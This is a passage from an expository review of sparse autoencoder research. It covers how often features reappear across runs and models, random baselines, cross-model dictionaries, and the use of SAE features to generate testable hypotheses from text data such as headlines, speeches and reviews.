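The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows an entry of the form

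d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. If training turns u towards a real feature, the entry has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves only 0.31 for u, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With no movement at all it was about 0.56, so even a small learned part seems to matter.

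The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for a feature library, because users work with the values the encoder computes and often don't need the decoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's entries had an interpretability score above 0.7. Features in an ordinary SAE are therefore better than random ones, though by less than a score of 0.90 suggests.

Among the tens of thousands of entries in a large dictionary, a few will track sentiment or a programming language fairly well by chance, whatever the training did. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs, and they recommend publishing the scores of all three baselines alongside those of any new design. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one chip, so the makers of a library could realistically do this.

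### Training the same SAE again

Another test is to train an SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Both had about 32,000 entries and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

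Entry numbers are arbitrary, so the entries first have to be paired. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For a larger SAE with 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

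Adding more runs increased the number of matches slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Agreement between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active entries per token, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for top-k SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for small dictionaries with that penalty.

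Descriptions of the unmatched entries scored lower on average, but some of these entries are still meaningful. The description of one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87. The entry it was paired with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A legal researcher could therefore have found the first SAE useful but not the second.

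Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. The shared seed may partly explain any similarity between features in neighbouring layers of that collection.

### Which entries come back

With only two runs, an entry either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, so they could estimate how often each entry reappears:

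p = (number of other SAEs with an entry whose cosine is at least 0.7) / 95.

The average was about 0.75, higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, probably in part because these dictionaries had only 16,384 entries and a match required only similar decoder directions. Many entries came back in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

Stable entries were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Their descriptions also differed. Among unstable entries, 39% of descriptions contained the word "substring" and 4% contained "phrase", compared with 11% and 32% among stable entries. GPT-5 classified entries as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

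The unstable entries still follow a pattern. Taken together, they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divides that part up differently. An invented example with three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose that one SAE has the entries

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1),

and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The entries in each set have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The highest cosine between an entry of one set and an entry of the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so no entries match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet combinations of the entries in either set can produce every point in the space, if we ignore the rule that SAE values can't be negative. A linear probe could do equally well with either set, but the three entries in one set would need different names from the three in the other.

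### More data, and other remedies

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether training on more data makes SAEs learn the same features. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's matching method to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of entries that match the reference for Gemma 2 2B.

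| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | Older ReLU design, same partner | Older ReLU design, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

An entry has the "same partner" when its encoder weights and its decoder weights both pair it with the same entry in the reference. A strict match also requires both cosines to be above 0.7. Having the same partner is weak evidence by itself that two entries represent the same feature. For example, one entry for medical words such as "cancer" had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

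Reconstruction was close to the reference after 25 million tokens, so someone judging by reconstruction error would stop long before the entries had stabilized. Interpretability scores were no better a guide, since they sometimes fell with more data.

Independent teams might agree even less than these figures suggest. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the entry has the same index number in both dictionaries. With 16,000 or more entries, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. The comparison also lacks a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from different starting weights, so it's unclear how close 29% is to the highest agreement one could expect.

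Ghosh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, an SAE trained on part of the data will learn the same dictionary entries as one trained on all of it, but only if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, as in the three-dimensional example, different runs can keep producing different ones however much data is used.

One remedy is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the entries of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 entries most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. A moderate number of runs was enough to make stable entries dominate. The further training made some entries less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. Stable entries also tend to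 be the common ones, so a pooled library may be repeatable partly because it leaves out rare concepts.

Another remedy restricts where entries can go. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), every entry has to be a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_n x_n, with all weights at least 0 and adding up to 1.

An ordinary SAE can place a dictionary entry anywhere, including in directions far from any data, whereas a restricted SAE keeps each entry within the region that the data occupy. In tests on four vision models, small changes to the training data could alter an ordinary SAE's dictionary a great deal. The restricted SAE reduced this instability. Older dictionary methods were also more stable than the ordinary SAE, but they reconstructed activations less well. Other proposals include Matryoshka training and training on text that the model wrote.

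### The shapes that each design can find

Two runs of the same SAE design could agree perfectly and still miss the same concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, explain why. An entry in a ReLU SAE, the basic kind, is active when

w · x + c > 0.

This describes everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Both designs therefore work for a concept only if a flat boundary can separate its activations from all other activations.

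A top-k entry is active when its value is among the k largest. If we leave out the constants, doubling x doubles all the values and doesn't change their order, so whether an entry is active depends only on the direction of x. Each entry therefore covers a wedge that starts at the centre of the space, and two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the centre activate the same entries. Top-k also gives every input the same number of active entries, although a yes-or-no fact may need one and a complicated story may need many.

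An entry with one threshold cannot isolate a concept in the middle of a range. For example, suppose a network stores a person's age as a single number and the concept is "teenager". An entry that is active from 13 up also includes every adult, and one that is active below 20 also includes every child. Two entries together could isolate teenagers.

Hindupur and colleagues propose SpaDE, which measures distance instead. Each entry has a prototype wᵢ, a typical point for its concept, and the values are

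z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …).

Sparsemax turns the list into nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and sets entries far below the largest to exactly 0. With prototypes at ages 8, 16 and 24 and λ = 0.1, the middle entry is 1 for every whole age from 13 to 19. At 12 and 20 it is 0.5, because another prototype is equally close.

In the team's experiments, SpaDE found concepts that ReLU and JumpReLU missed. These experiments used artificial clusters, a small language model trained on formal languages, and DINOv2 activations for images from ten classes, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in large language models. Still, an SAE's design may leave a concept out of the library even if the network represents it clearly. Comparing dictionaries from two designs can reveal some of these gaps, while repeated runs of one design can't.

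### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that networks have a definite set of features and that runs disagree because each SAE finds only part of it, not because no such set exists. The paper assumes, as SAEs do, that a network's activations are a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. It also assumes that the directions overlap little enough for the feature values to be recoverable. It calls these features atoms and proves that, under these assumptions, they are essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries for one input.

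Their main theorem concerns SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A well-trained SAE with m entries and the right sparsity recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If the r-th most common atom has a share proportional to 1/r², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary has to be four times as large to guarantee twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem promises.

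Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 entries.

The first prediction is that many entries in a small dictionary will reappear in all the larger ones. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73% of entries for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share entries. Between 26% and 59% of entries matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most.

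The third prediction is that large dictionaries will contain both broad and narrow features. Earlier work had found that a broad feature often splits into narrow ones as dictionaries grow, and Peng and colleagues predict that the broad one will eventually return. They found an example in text beginning with "a". In the smallest dictionary, one entry detected at least 88% of the test items beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 entries, the closest match detected all the "ah" items but only 24% to 39% of the other three groups, which had their own entries. With 131,072 entries, a single entry again detected at least 93% of each group. The dip disappeared when the team allowed more active entries in the smaller dictionaries, so the sparsity setting probably caused much of it.

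These results fit the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found. About 3,000 entries persisted from the 4,096-entry Gemini dictionary, which is just over 2% of the size of the largest one. A dictionary can have a dependable core of common features and a long tail that changes from run to run. The results from the planted features and the 96 SAEs for GPT-2 also suggest this pattern.

The tests are weaker evidence that atoms exist, because common patterns in the training texts could also produce persistent entries, even if the network isn't built from a fixed set of parts. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would help distinguish these explanations. Peng and colleagues also used one embedding per text. They suggest next testing activations inside language models, which most published SAEs use.

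### Whether different networks learn the same features

A library would be much more useful if its entries corresponded to features of every good network, not only the one it came from. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) starts from the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, different networks trained on sufficiently rich data may learn the same underlying structure of reality, each in its own coordinates.

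Peng and colleagues found some direct evidence that the features are real and repeatable by running their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries on the same texts. The values of about 11,000 pairs of entries correlated at 0.7 or higher, and 27,000 pairs correlated at 0.5 or higher. The matches include specific topics such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the spaces spanned by SAE features were similar across language models, even though individual entries differed.

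But 11,000 pairs are only about 8% of each dictionary, and 27,000 are about 21%. Two SAEs for the same network can differ in more than half of their entries, so the low figures may partly be due to differences between the SAEs rather than between the networks. The entries that do match could do so because large models learn from similar collections of web text, whether or not the models found the structure of the world.

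Network Dissection showed that the training task also affects which features a network develops. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2021) reports that two image networks trained separately on similar classes had an average correlation of only 0.34 between their features, even after the researchers reordered the features to match as well as possible. This is evidence against the idea that networks develop the same individual units. It is weaker evidence about whether they hold the same information, because one network may spread across several units what another keeps in one.

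### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can train one dictionary on several networks at once, instead of training separate dictionaries and checking whether they agree. In a universal SAE (USAE), each network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same list of entries. Each training step picks one network at random and encodes its activations for a picture, and the USAE is trained to reconstruct every network's activations from that encoding. If entry 57 is active for wheels in one network, the other decoders must learn to translate entry 57 into their own networks' coordinates. SPARC also requires the same entries to be active for all the networks.

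Zhu and Luo point out that each network still has its own directions under both methods, and only the numbering is common. Their gated version, GB-SAE, has a single shared set of directions. It first converts each network's activations into a list of 768 numbers with a fixed random projection. One encoder then turns this list into values z for 6,144 entries, at most 32 of them active. A learned number g between 0 and 1 splits each value between two dictionaries:

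activations ≈ (g × z) D_shared + ((1 − g) × z) D_private.

All the networks use the same D_shared, but each has its own D_private. If g = 0.9, for example, an entry of 2 contributes 1.8 through the shared dictionary and 0.2 through the private one. Training pushes each g towards 0 or 1, so most entries should end up either shared or private.

Another part of the training rewards networks for giving the same picture similar shared values. It uses the same kind of ratio as the IoU in Network Dissection, with feature values in place of areas:

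(sum of the smaller values) / (sum of the larger values).

If three entries are (0.6, 0.4, 0) for one network and (0.6, 0, 0.4) for another, the ratio is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

Zhu and Luo trained the dictionary on three image networks: ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The shared part explained about 54% of the variance in their activations, and both parts together explained 60%. An ordinary SAE made for one network explained 71%. USAE and SPARC explained only 20% and 41% when they reconstructed one network's activations from another's. Zhu and Luo compare these figures with their 54%, but their method reconstructed each network's activations from that same network's activations, which is easier.

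They then trained simple classifiers and search tools on each kind of feature. The searches used a picture's features from one network to find either the same picture or another of the same class among a different network's features.

| Features | ImageNet classification | Same picture ranked first | Same class ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly projected activations | 76% | 96% | 48% |
| USAE | 72% | 91% | 44% |
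| SPARC | 78% | 47% | 52% |
| GB-SAE, shared part | 86% | 99% | 57% |

GB-SAE's lead in classification is probably smaller than it looks. The 76% is the average of three separate networks, and ViT alone reached 85%. GB-SAE's only figure, 86%, seems to come from features averaged over all three networks. If so, a user would run three networks instead of one to gain one percentage point. The search results also use averaged features, which probably makes a match easier to find.

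In the first row, with only a trained linear layer on top of randomly projected activations, the search ranked the same picture first 96% of the time. Without that layer, it did no better than chance. The networks therefore hold much of the same information about a picture, and a linear change of coordinates is enough to line it up. This supports a modest form of the universality claim, although identifying the same picture doesn't require the networks to share nameable concepts.

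The shared dictionary makes some matching possible without a trained search layer. Its results were up to a hundred times better than chance but still low. In a version with four networks and about 5,000 pictures, the right picture ranked first in 3% of cases and in the top 50 in 21%.

Zhu and Luo also attached CLIP, a model the dictionary had not been trained on. They kept the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary fixed and trained only a linear input layer and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared dictionary explained about half of the variance, and the private one raised the total to 83%. They didn't test whether the shared entries still stood for the same concepts in CLIP, so anyone who wanted to reuse the entries' names would have to check that first.

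### Networks with interchangeable parts

All these methods align networks that were trained separately. In a proposal first released in 2020, Gygli and colleagues suggested making networks compatible from the beginning. They imagined a large library of network parts that designers could combine as car makers combine standard components. One part would turn pictures into features, and another, called a head, would use the features for a task.

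They tested this with two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine classes. They trained a network on each, split each network into a feature part and a head, and joined the feature part of one to the head of the other without further training. The table shows how accurate the recombined networks were.

| How the two networks were trained | Accuracy after swapping |
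|---|---|
| Independently | 10.6% |
| From the same random starting weights | 25.1% |
| With a common extra head that predicts how far a picture has been rotated | 50.1% |
| With a common extra head that recognises the nine shared classes | 65.8% |
| With all three measures | 76.7% |
| No swapping, for comparison | 85.6% |

The common head works because both networks have to produce features that it can use. It doesn't reduce accuracy on the original tasks, where the compatible networks scored 86.3%. The networks' features still differ. The head for shared classes made swapping far more successful, even though the feature correlation was only 0.19, lower than the 0.34 for independent networks after reordering. A library can therefore have interchangeable parts without a matching entry for every feature.

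The two networks were harder to make compatible when they started from different pretrained weights. Accuracy fell from 50.1% to 19.7% with the rotation head and from 65.8% to 52.3% with the class head. When both networks started from the same pretrained weights, accuracy was 74.3% even without a common head.

The same approach could keep a library usable when the network behind it changes. Gygli and colleagues trained three networks of different designs with one common head, using only five of the CIFAR-10 classes. They then used one of the networks to update the head to recognise all ten classes, and attached the updated head to the other two. Those two reached 91.7% and 91.6% accuracy, compared with 94.6% and 93.3% for networks trained on all ten classes from the start. This approach requires control over how the networks are trained, but the makers of most published SAE collections start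 with a finished model.

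## Finding factors that nobody had listed

A feature can suggest a useful explanation even if it would not reappear in a second training run, because people can check the explanation on new data. Suppose an editor wants to know why some headlines get more clicks than others. A large set of features gives the editor hundreds of possible explanations that nobody had to think of first, and the editor can use the click counts to choose which ones to investigate further.

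### From texts to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this idea into a procedure called HypotheSAEs. It starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as speeches and the speaker's party, and produces 20 short descriptions that should predict the outcome:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI converts each text into 1,536 numbers.
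2. A top-k SAE learns a dictionary from these embeddings, which gives every text a value for every entry.
3. A linear formula predicts the outcome from these values. Its weights β minimise the average error plus λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …), and the researchers adjust λ until exactly 20 weights differ from zero.
4. For each of the 20 entries, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what sets the first ten apart. It makes three attempts, and the researchers keep the description that best separates strong from weak cases in a sample of 200 texts.
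5. A smaller language model reads texts held back from the earlier steps and marks which descriptions fit each one. A new regression predicts the outcome from these marks alone.

The last step doesn't use the SAE, so a description that doesn't match its entry will tend to predict poorly and drop out. Because the regression tests 20 descriptions at once, each has to pass a stricter significance threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

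HypotheSAEs trains a new, small dictionary for each dataset, with 4,096 entries for speeches and 288 for headlines. It therefore reuses a general embedding model, but not a feature library in the strict sense.

A theorem describes how much predictive power a feature can lose when a description replaces it. For a feature that is either on or off, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without it. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

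S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the feature or without the concept).

Precision here is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Suppose both are 0.9, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 95% of speeches. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. If speeches with the feature come from Republicans 30 percentage points more often than speeches without it, then speeches with the concept must come from Republicans at least 19.5 points more often than speeches without the concept.

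When precision and recall are both 0.84, δ is about 0.17. All but one of the significant headline concepts had a smaller difference than that. The theorem therefore guarantees little for effects this small, and the evidence for them has to come from the held-out texts.

### Headlines, speeches and reviews

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. The task was to predict which of two headlines had the higher click rate. The speeches came from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, and the third dataset was restaurant reviews with star ratings.

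Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics and has a language model label them. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it directly for hypotheses.

The table gives the number of significant descriptions out of 20, followed by how well all 20 together predict the outcome. For headlines and speeches, this second number is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. For reviews, it is the share of variation explained.

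| Method | Headlines | Speeches | Reviews | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15; 0.69 | 15; 0.70 | 15; 0.76 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| BERTopic | 1; 0.62 | 10; 0.64 | 12; 0.65 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| NLParam | 5; 0.66 | 8; 0.65 | 11; 0.58 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| HypoGeniC | 3; 0.65 | 5; 0.68 | 12; 0.78 | $11.02, 10 hours |

HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better, but Movva's team point out that its best descriptions, such as disappointment with the overall experience, almost restate the rating. In their own list, about six of the 15 significant descriptions for reviews are versions of "the staff were rude" or "the service was bad", so the count overstates the number of separate findings.

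In headlines, mentions of surprise or shock, references to images, and stories about a woman's personal journey predicted more clicks. Questions to the reader, environmental issues, and projects that help a community predicted fewer. A news editor could try out most of these features.

The results for speeches are less surprising. Criticism of the Iraq war and of tax breaks for the wealthy pointed strongly to Democrats, and mentions of illegal immigration pointed to Republicans. The strongest Republican sign was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a difference of 30 points. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party does most of the procedural work, so this phrase probably reflects who was in charge more than what Republicans believe. A description about economic growth differed by only one point and was significant only because the regression held the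 other 19 descriptions fixed.

None of these datasets has a list of true answers, so the team also made datasets with known answers. They labelled Wikipedia articles 1 if they belonged to one of five topics and 0 otherwise, then checked whether the method could recover the topics. It found tropical storms and episodes of *The Simpsons*, but its descriptions can be roughly right while being too narrow or too broad. It described roads in the north-eastern United States as New York State routes, and battles since 1800 as historical battles. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the descriptions pick out the right articles, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two. With 15 topics, its score fell to 0.47.

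### What the SAE contributes

The other methods differ from HypotheSAEs in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE. The published version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* adds a test that changes only the source of the features. Over the three datasets, the SAE produced 45 significant descriptions, selecting and naming 20 of the raw embedding numbers produced 30, and a small network with 20 hidden units produced 27.

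Average predictive performance was similar, at 0.717 with the SAE and 0.706 with the raw numbers. But the descriptions matched the SAE features much better, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.55 for the raw numbers. The SAE therefore helps mainly by giving the language model features it can describe.

Three computational researchers also rated the significant descriptions for headlines and speeches. They found 24 of the SAE's 30 descriptions helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. BERTopic came second, with 7 descriptions rated both helpful and interpretable.

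The quality of a feature's description matters considerably. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews and compared the best-matching with the worst-matching. The best explained 76% of the variation in ratings and the worst 61%. For example, one feature responded to disputes over bills and refunds, but a vaguer description of it, about the restaurant trying to deal with a complaint, had almost no correlation with the rating.

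They also measured where predictive power was lost. For speeches, the only loss came from keeping just 20 of the 4,096 features, which suggests that there were more than 20 factors to find. For headlines, the largest loss came earlier, when replacing the embeddings with SAE features lowered the AUC by 0.08. So the embeddings contain something that affects or correlates with clicks but can't be recovered from the 288 features by a linear formula. A larger dictionary didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.

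### Known and unknown concepts

These results are much more encouraging than those from Kantamneni's 113 probing tasks or AxBench, in which SAEs lost to simple methods. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) propose that the difference depends on what the researcher starts with. In the unsuccessful tasks, the researcher already has a concept, such as basketball players, and wants to detect it or make a model write about it, whereas in the successful ones the researcher has a question and wants a concept as the answer.

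They give two reasons why this matters. Someone who already has a concept can collect examples of it and train a probe on the full activations, which hold at least as much information as the SAE's features. Someone without a concept needs a list of candidates that is short enough to search and precise enough to be informative. Mistakes also do less harm in the second case. If a feature misses half the headlines about surprise, a detector built on it will miss them too, but a hypothesis about surprise is still tested on new headlines.

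Their examples include the workings of language models. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Experiments that intervened in the model confirmed this. If the feature had responded to animals in general, it would have been much harder to tell whether the model was planning a rhyme.

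Finding differences between models is another promising use. Tjuatja and Neubig, whose work Peng and colleagues also describe, found that a larger version of the language model OLMo2 gave old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", higher probability than a smaller version did. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to compare the replies of different chat models. It found that Grok-4 offered further help more often than GPT-5 did, and that corrupted characters were more common in replies by GPT-OSS-120B than in those by a Qwen model. Few people would have thought to check for corrupted characters. However, the software that stored the replies could also have introduced them.

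### The case against the distinction

The dataset faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found complicate this position. The link between full stops and ChatGPT's texts was an unknown concept in Peng's sense, but the researchers could also find it with logistic regression on the raw activations.

The SAE was still more convenient, because an ordinary probe returns one mixed direction and a reader has to work out what its highest-scoring texts have in common. That may be easy if they share a misplaced full stop, but hard if they share a combination of ten weak cues. The test without an SAE supports Peng's side, but it used a language model to name individual embedding dimensions or hidden units. It did not include the Kantamneni team's method of training the best possible probe and reading its highest-scoring texts.

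The comparison also depends on the language models available in early 2025. Movva's team gave GPT-4o small samples of texts partly because models could then handle only a few examples at a time. Current models can read far more text and reason about it much better, so asking one directly is now a stronger alternative. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports in its abstract that SAE features were still cheaper and more reliable than language models on four data-analysis tasks.

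Researchers also disagree about what the probing results imply about SAEs. After a Google DeepMind team reported that SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent on unfamiliar inputs, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested whether a classifier that relies on a few concepts generalises better. That could be false even if the SAE were perfect, with a clear feature for every concept in the model.

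A member of the team replied that the size of the gap was the problem. If the SAE had found the right concept for harmful intent, its probe should at least have come close. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. An SAE that correctly found the model's version would then perform worse than a probe trained on the human version.

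Marks is right that a low probing score doesn't show which of these things went wrong. But the negative results still hold for someone who wants a ready-made detector, because the reason for a low score makes little difference to them.

The two sides disagreed less about discovery. The team member thought most of the attractive uses of SAEs were in generating hypotheses. Another participant compared SAEs to clustering and was unsure whether they generated hypotheses better than methods that need only a model's outputs.

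Marks estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He saw more value in removing a known cue when no labelled data can isolate it, as Rao's team did when they deleted all concepts unrelated to birds. Based on Peng's distinction, we would expect SAEs to be bad at this because it uses known concepts. However, in Marks's example, which removed gender information from a biography classifier, simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some recent results with known concepts are positive.

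### New to the analyst or new to science

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, and the discovery is only that it predicts clicks. By this definition, a finding can be new to the person running the analysis but familiar to everyone else in the field.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions added predictive power to findings from earlier studies. Economists had published 300 phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speeches. Counts of these phrases predicted the party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 SAE descriptions raised it to 0.74. In a regression that included the phrase counts, 28 of the 33 descriptions remained significant. For headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model had an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from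 HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

This is good evidence that the descriptions add information to those two lists, but weaker evidence that they are new to science. The phrase list already linked "oil companies" to Democrats, and the SAE description added that the speakers were criticising the companies. Earlier work had found that negative words attract clicks, and HypotheSAEs narrowed this to embarrassment and offensive behaviour. Such findings usefully make known patterns more precise, but a political scientist could have guessed many of them.

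Ludwig and Mullainathan set a higher standard in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They studied how judges in a North Carolina county decided whether to jail defendants before trial. A deep network given only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions.

To find out what the network was using, the researchers trained a second network to generate artificial faces, then altered a face step by step so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. People looked at pairs of these faces and described the difference in their own words. Their descriptions produced two factors, since defendants who looked well groomed and those with fuller, heavier faces were less likely to go to jail. Other people then rated the real mug shots for these two qualities, and the ratings predicted the judges' decisions.

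Ludwig and Mullainathan checked that race, other demographic facts and facial traits already known to psychologists did not explain the two factors. Neither ordinary people nor experts seemed to know about the factors already. These checks go further than comparing a result with one or two published lists, so the study is the best example here of factors that were probably new to science. The method used no feature library or SAE. The network only produced examples that differed in the relevant way, and people named the factors.

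*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) places SAE methods in the research tradition that this study belongs to. It recommends generating and testing hypotheses on a large scale. As a dictionary provides more candidates, more of them will fit the data by chance, so the testing has to become stricter.

### Asking for a feature where the model is wrong

HypotheSAEs creates its features before looking at the outcome. *GenZ* (Jojic and Jojic, 2025) instead uses the errors of its current model to choose which feature to look for next. It starts with a statistical model that predicts an outcome from a few yes-or-no features. It then divides the items into two groups in whichever way would most improve the predictions, without regard to what the items are. It shows members of both groups to GPT-5, which describes how the groups differ, and GPT-4 checks every item against that description.

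The model estimates an error rate e for the language model's answers. The log-odds that an item has a feature are

log p(y | feature present) − log p(y | feature absent) ± log((1 − e)/e),

where y is the outcome. The sign is plus if the language model says that the feature applies and minus if it says that it doesn't. While searching for a new feature, Jojic and Jojic set its e to 0.5. The last term is then log 1 = 0, so only the outcome determines the groups.

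One example of this uses the numbers from 0 to 511, each written as a string, with its value as the outcome. The best first split separates numbers below 256 from the rest, and the model then predicts the average of each half, 127.5 or 383.5. These predictions are too low for 128–255 and 384–511 and too high for the other numbers, which gives the second split. After nine rounds, GPT-5 had described all nine binary digits, and the model predicted every number exactly.

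For a more realistic test, they predicted the prices of 535 houses from text descriptions of their photographs and basic facts about them. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.12. For a baseline, they gave GPT-5 all the houses with their prices, including the test houses, which gave the baseline an unfair advantage. GPT-5 suggested 52 useful features, and predictions from the best selection of these were typically off by a factor of about 1.46.

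The discovered features are less interesting than the accuracy. Of the 23 on the published list, 14 are locations, mostly single zip codes. Estate agents already know that location matters, and the data already included the zip code. GPT-5's 52 suggestions are features such as pools, floors and kitchens, and none is a town or a zip code. Adding the zip code to the baseline as an ordinary variable might have closed much of the accuracy gap, but Jojic and Jojic don't report that comparison.

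They also tested GenZ on 512 popular films, each described by 32 numbers computed from Netflix ratings so that films with similar audiences had similar numbers. GenZ predicted these numbers from only a film's title and year, with an average cosine similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for features that GPT-5 suggested from the task description. Matching GenZ's similarity from ratings alone would take about 4,000 ratings.

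GPT-5's own suggestions were about plots, moods and genres. GenZ found narrow ranges of release years, major awards, franchises, the actor Tom Hanks and the composer John Williams. This suggests that audiences overlap partly because of prestige and familiar names, which a list based on story content would miss. Some of the descriptions, such as "Includes multiple films starring Tom Hanks", can only be true of a group of films, so it's unclear how the language model that checks each film should apply them.

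### Predictors and causes

A factor can be new, real and useful for prediction without causing the outcome. One discovered house feature is a strip of round light bulbs above the bathroom mirror. It probably helps predict the price because such lighting suggests that nobody has renovated the bathroom for decades, so replacing the bulbs would hardly change the price. A zip code also stands in for other factors, such as schools, jobs and climate.

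In the Congressional data, by contrast, a speaker's party influences what they say. Criticising tax breaks doesn't make a speaker a Democrat, so the description is useful only as an account of how the parties differ.

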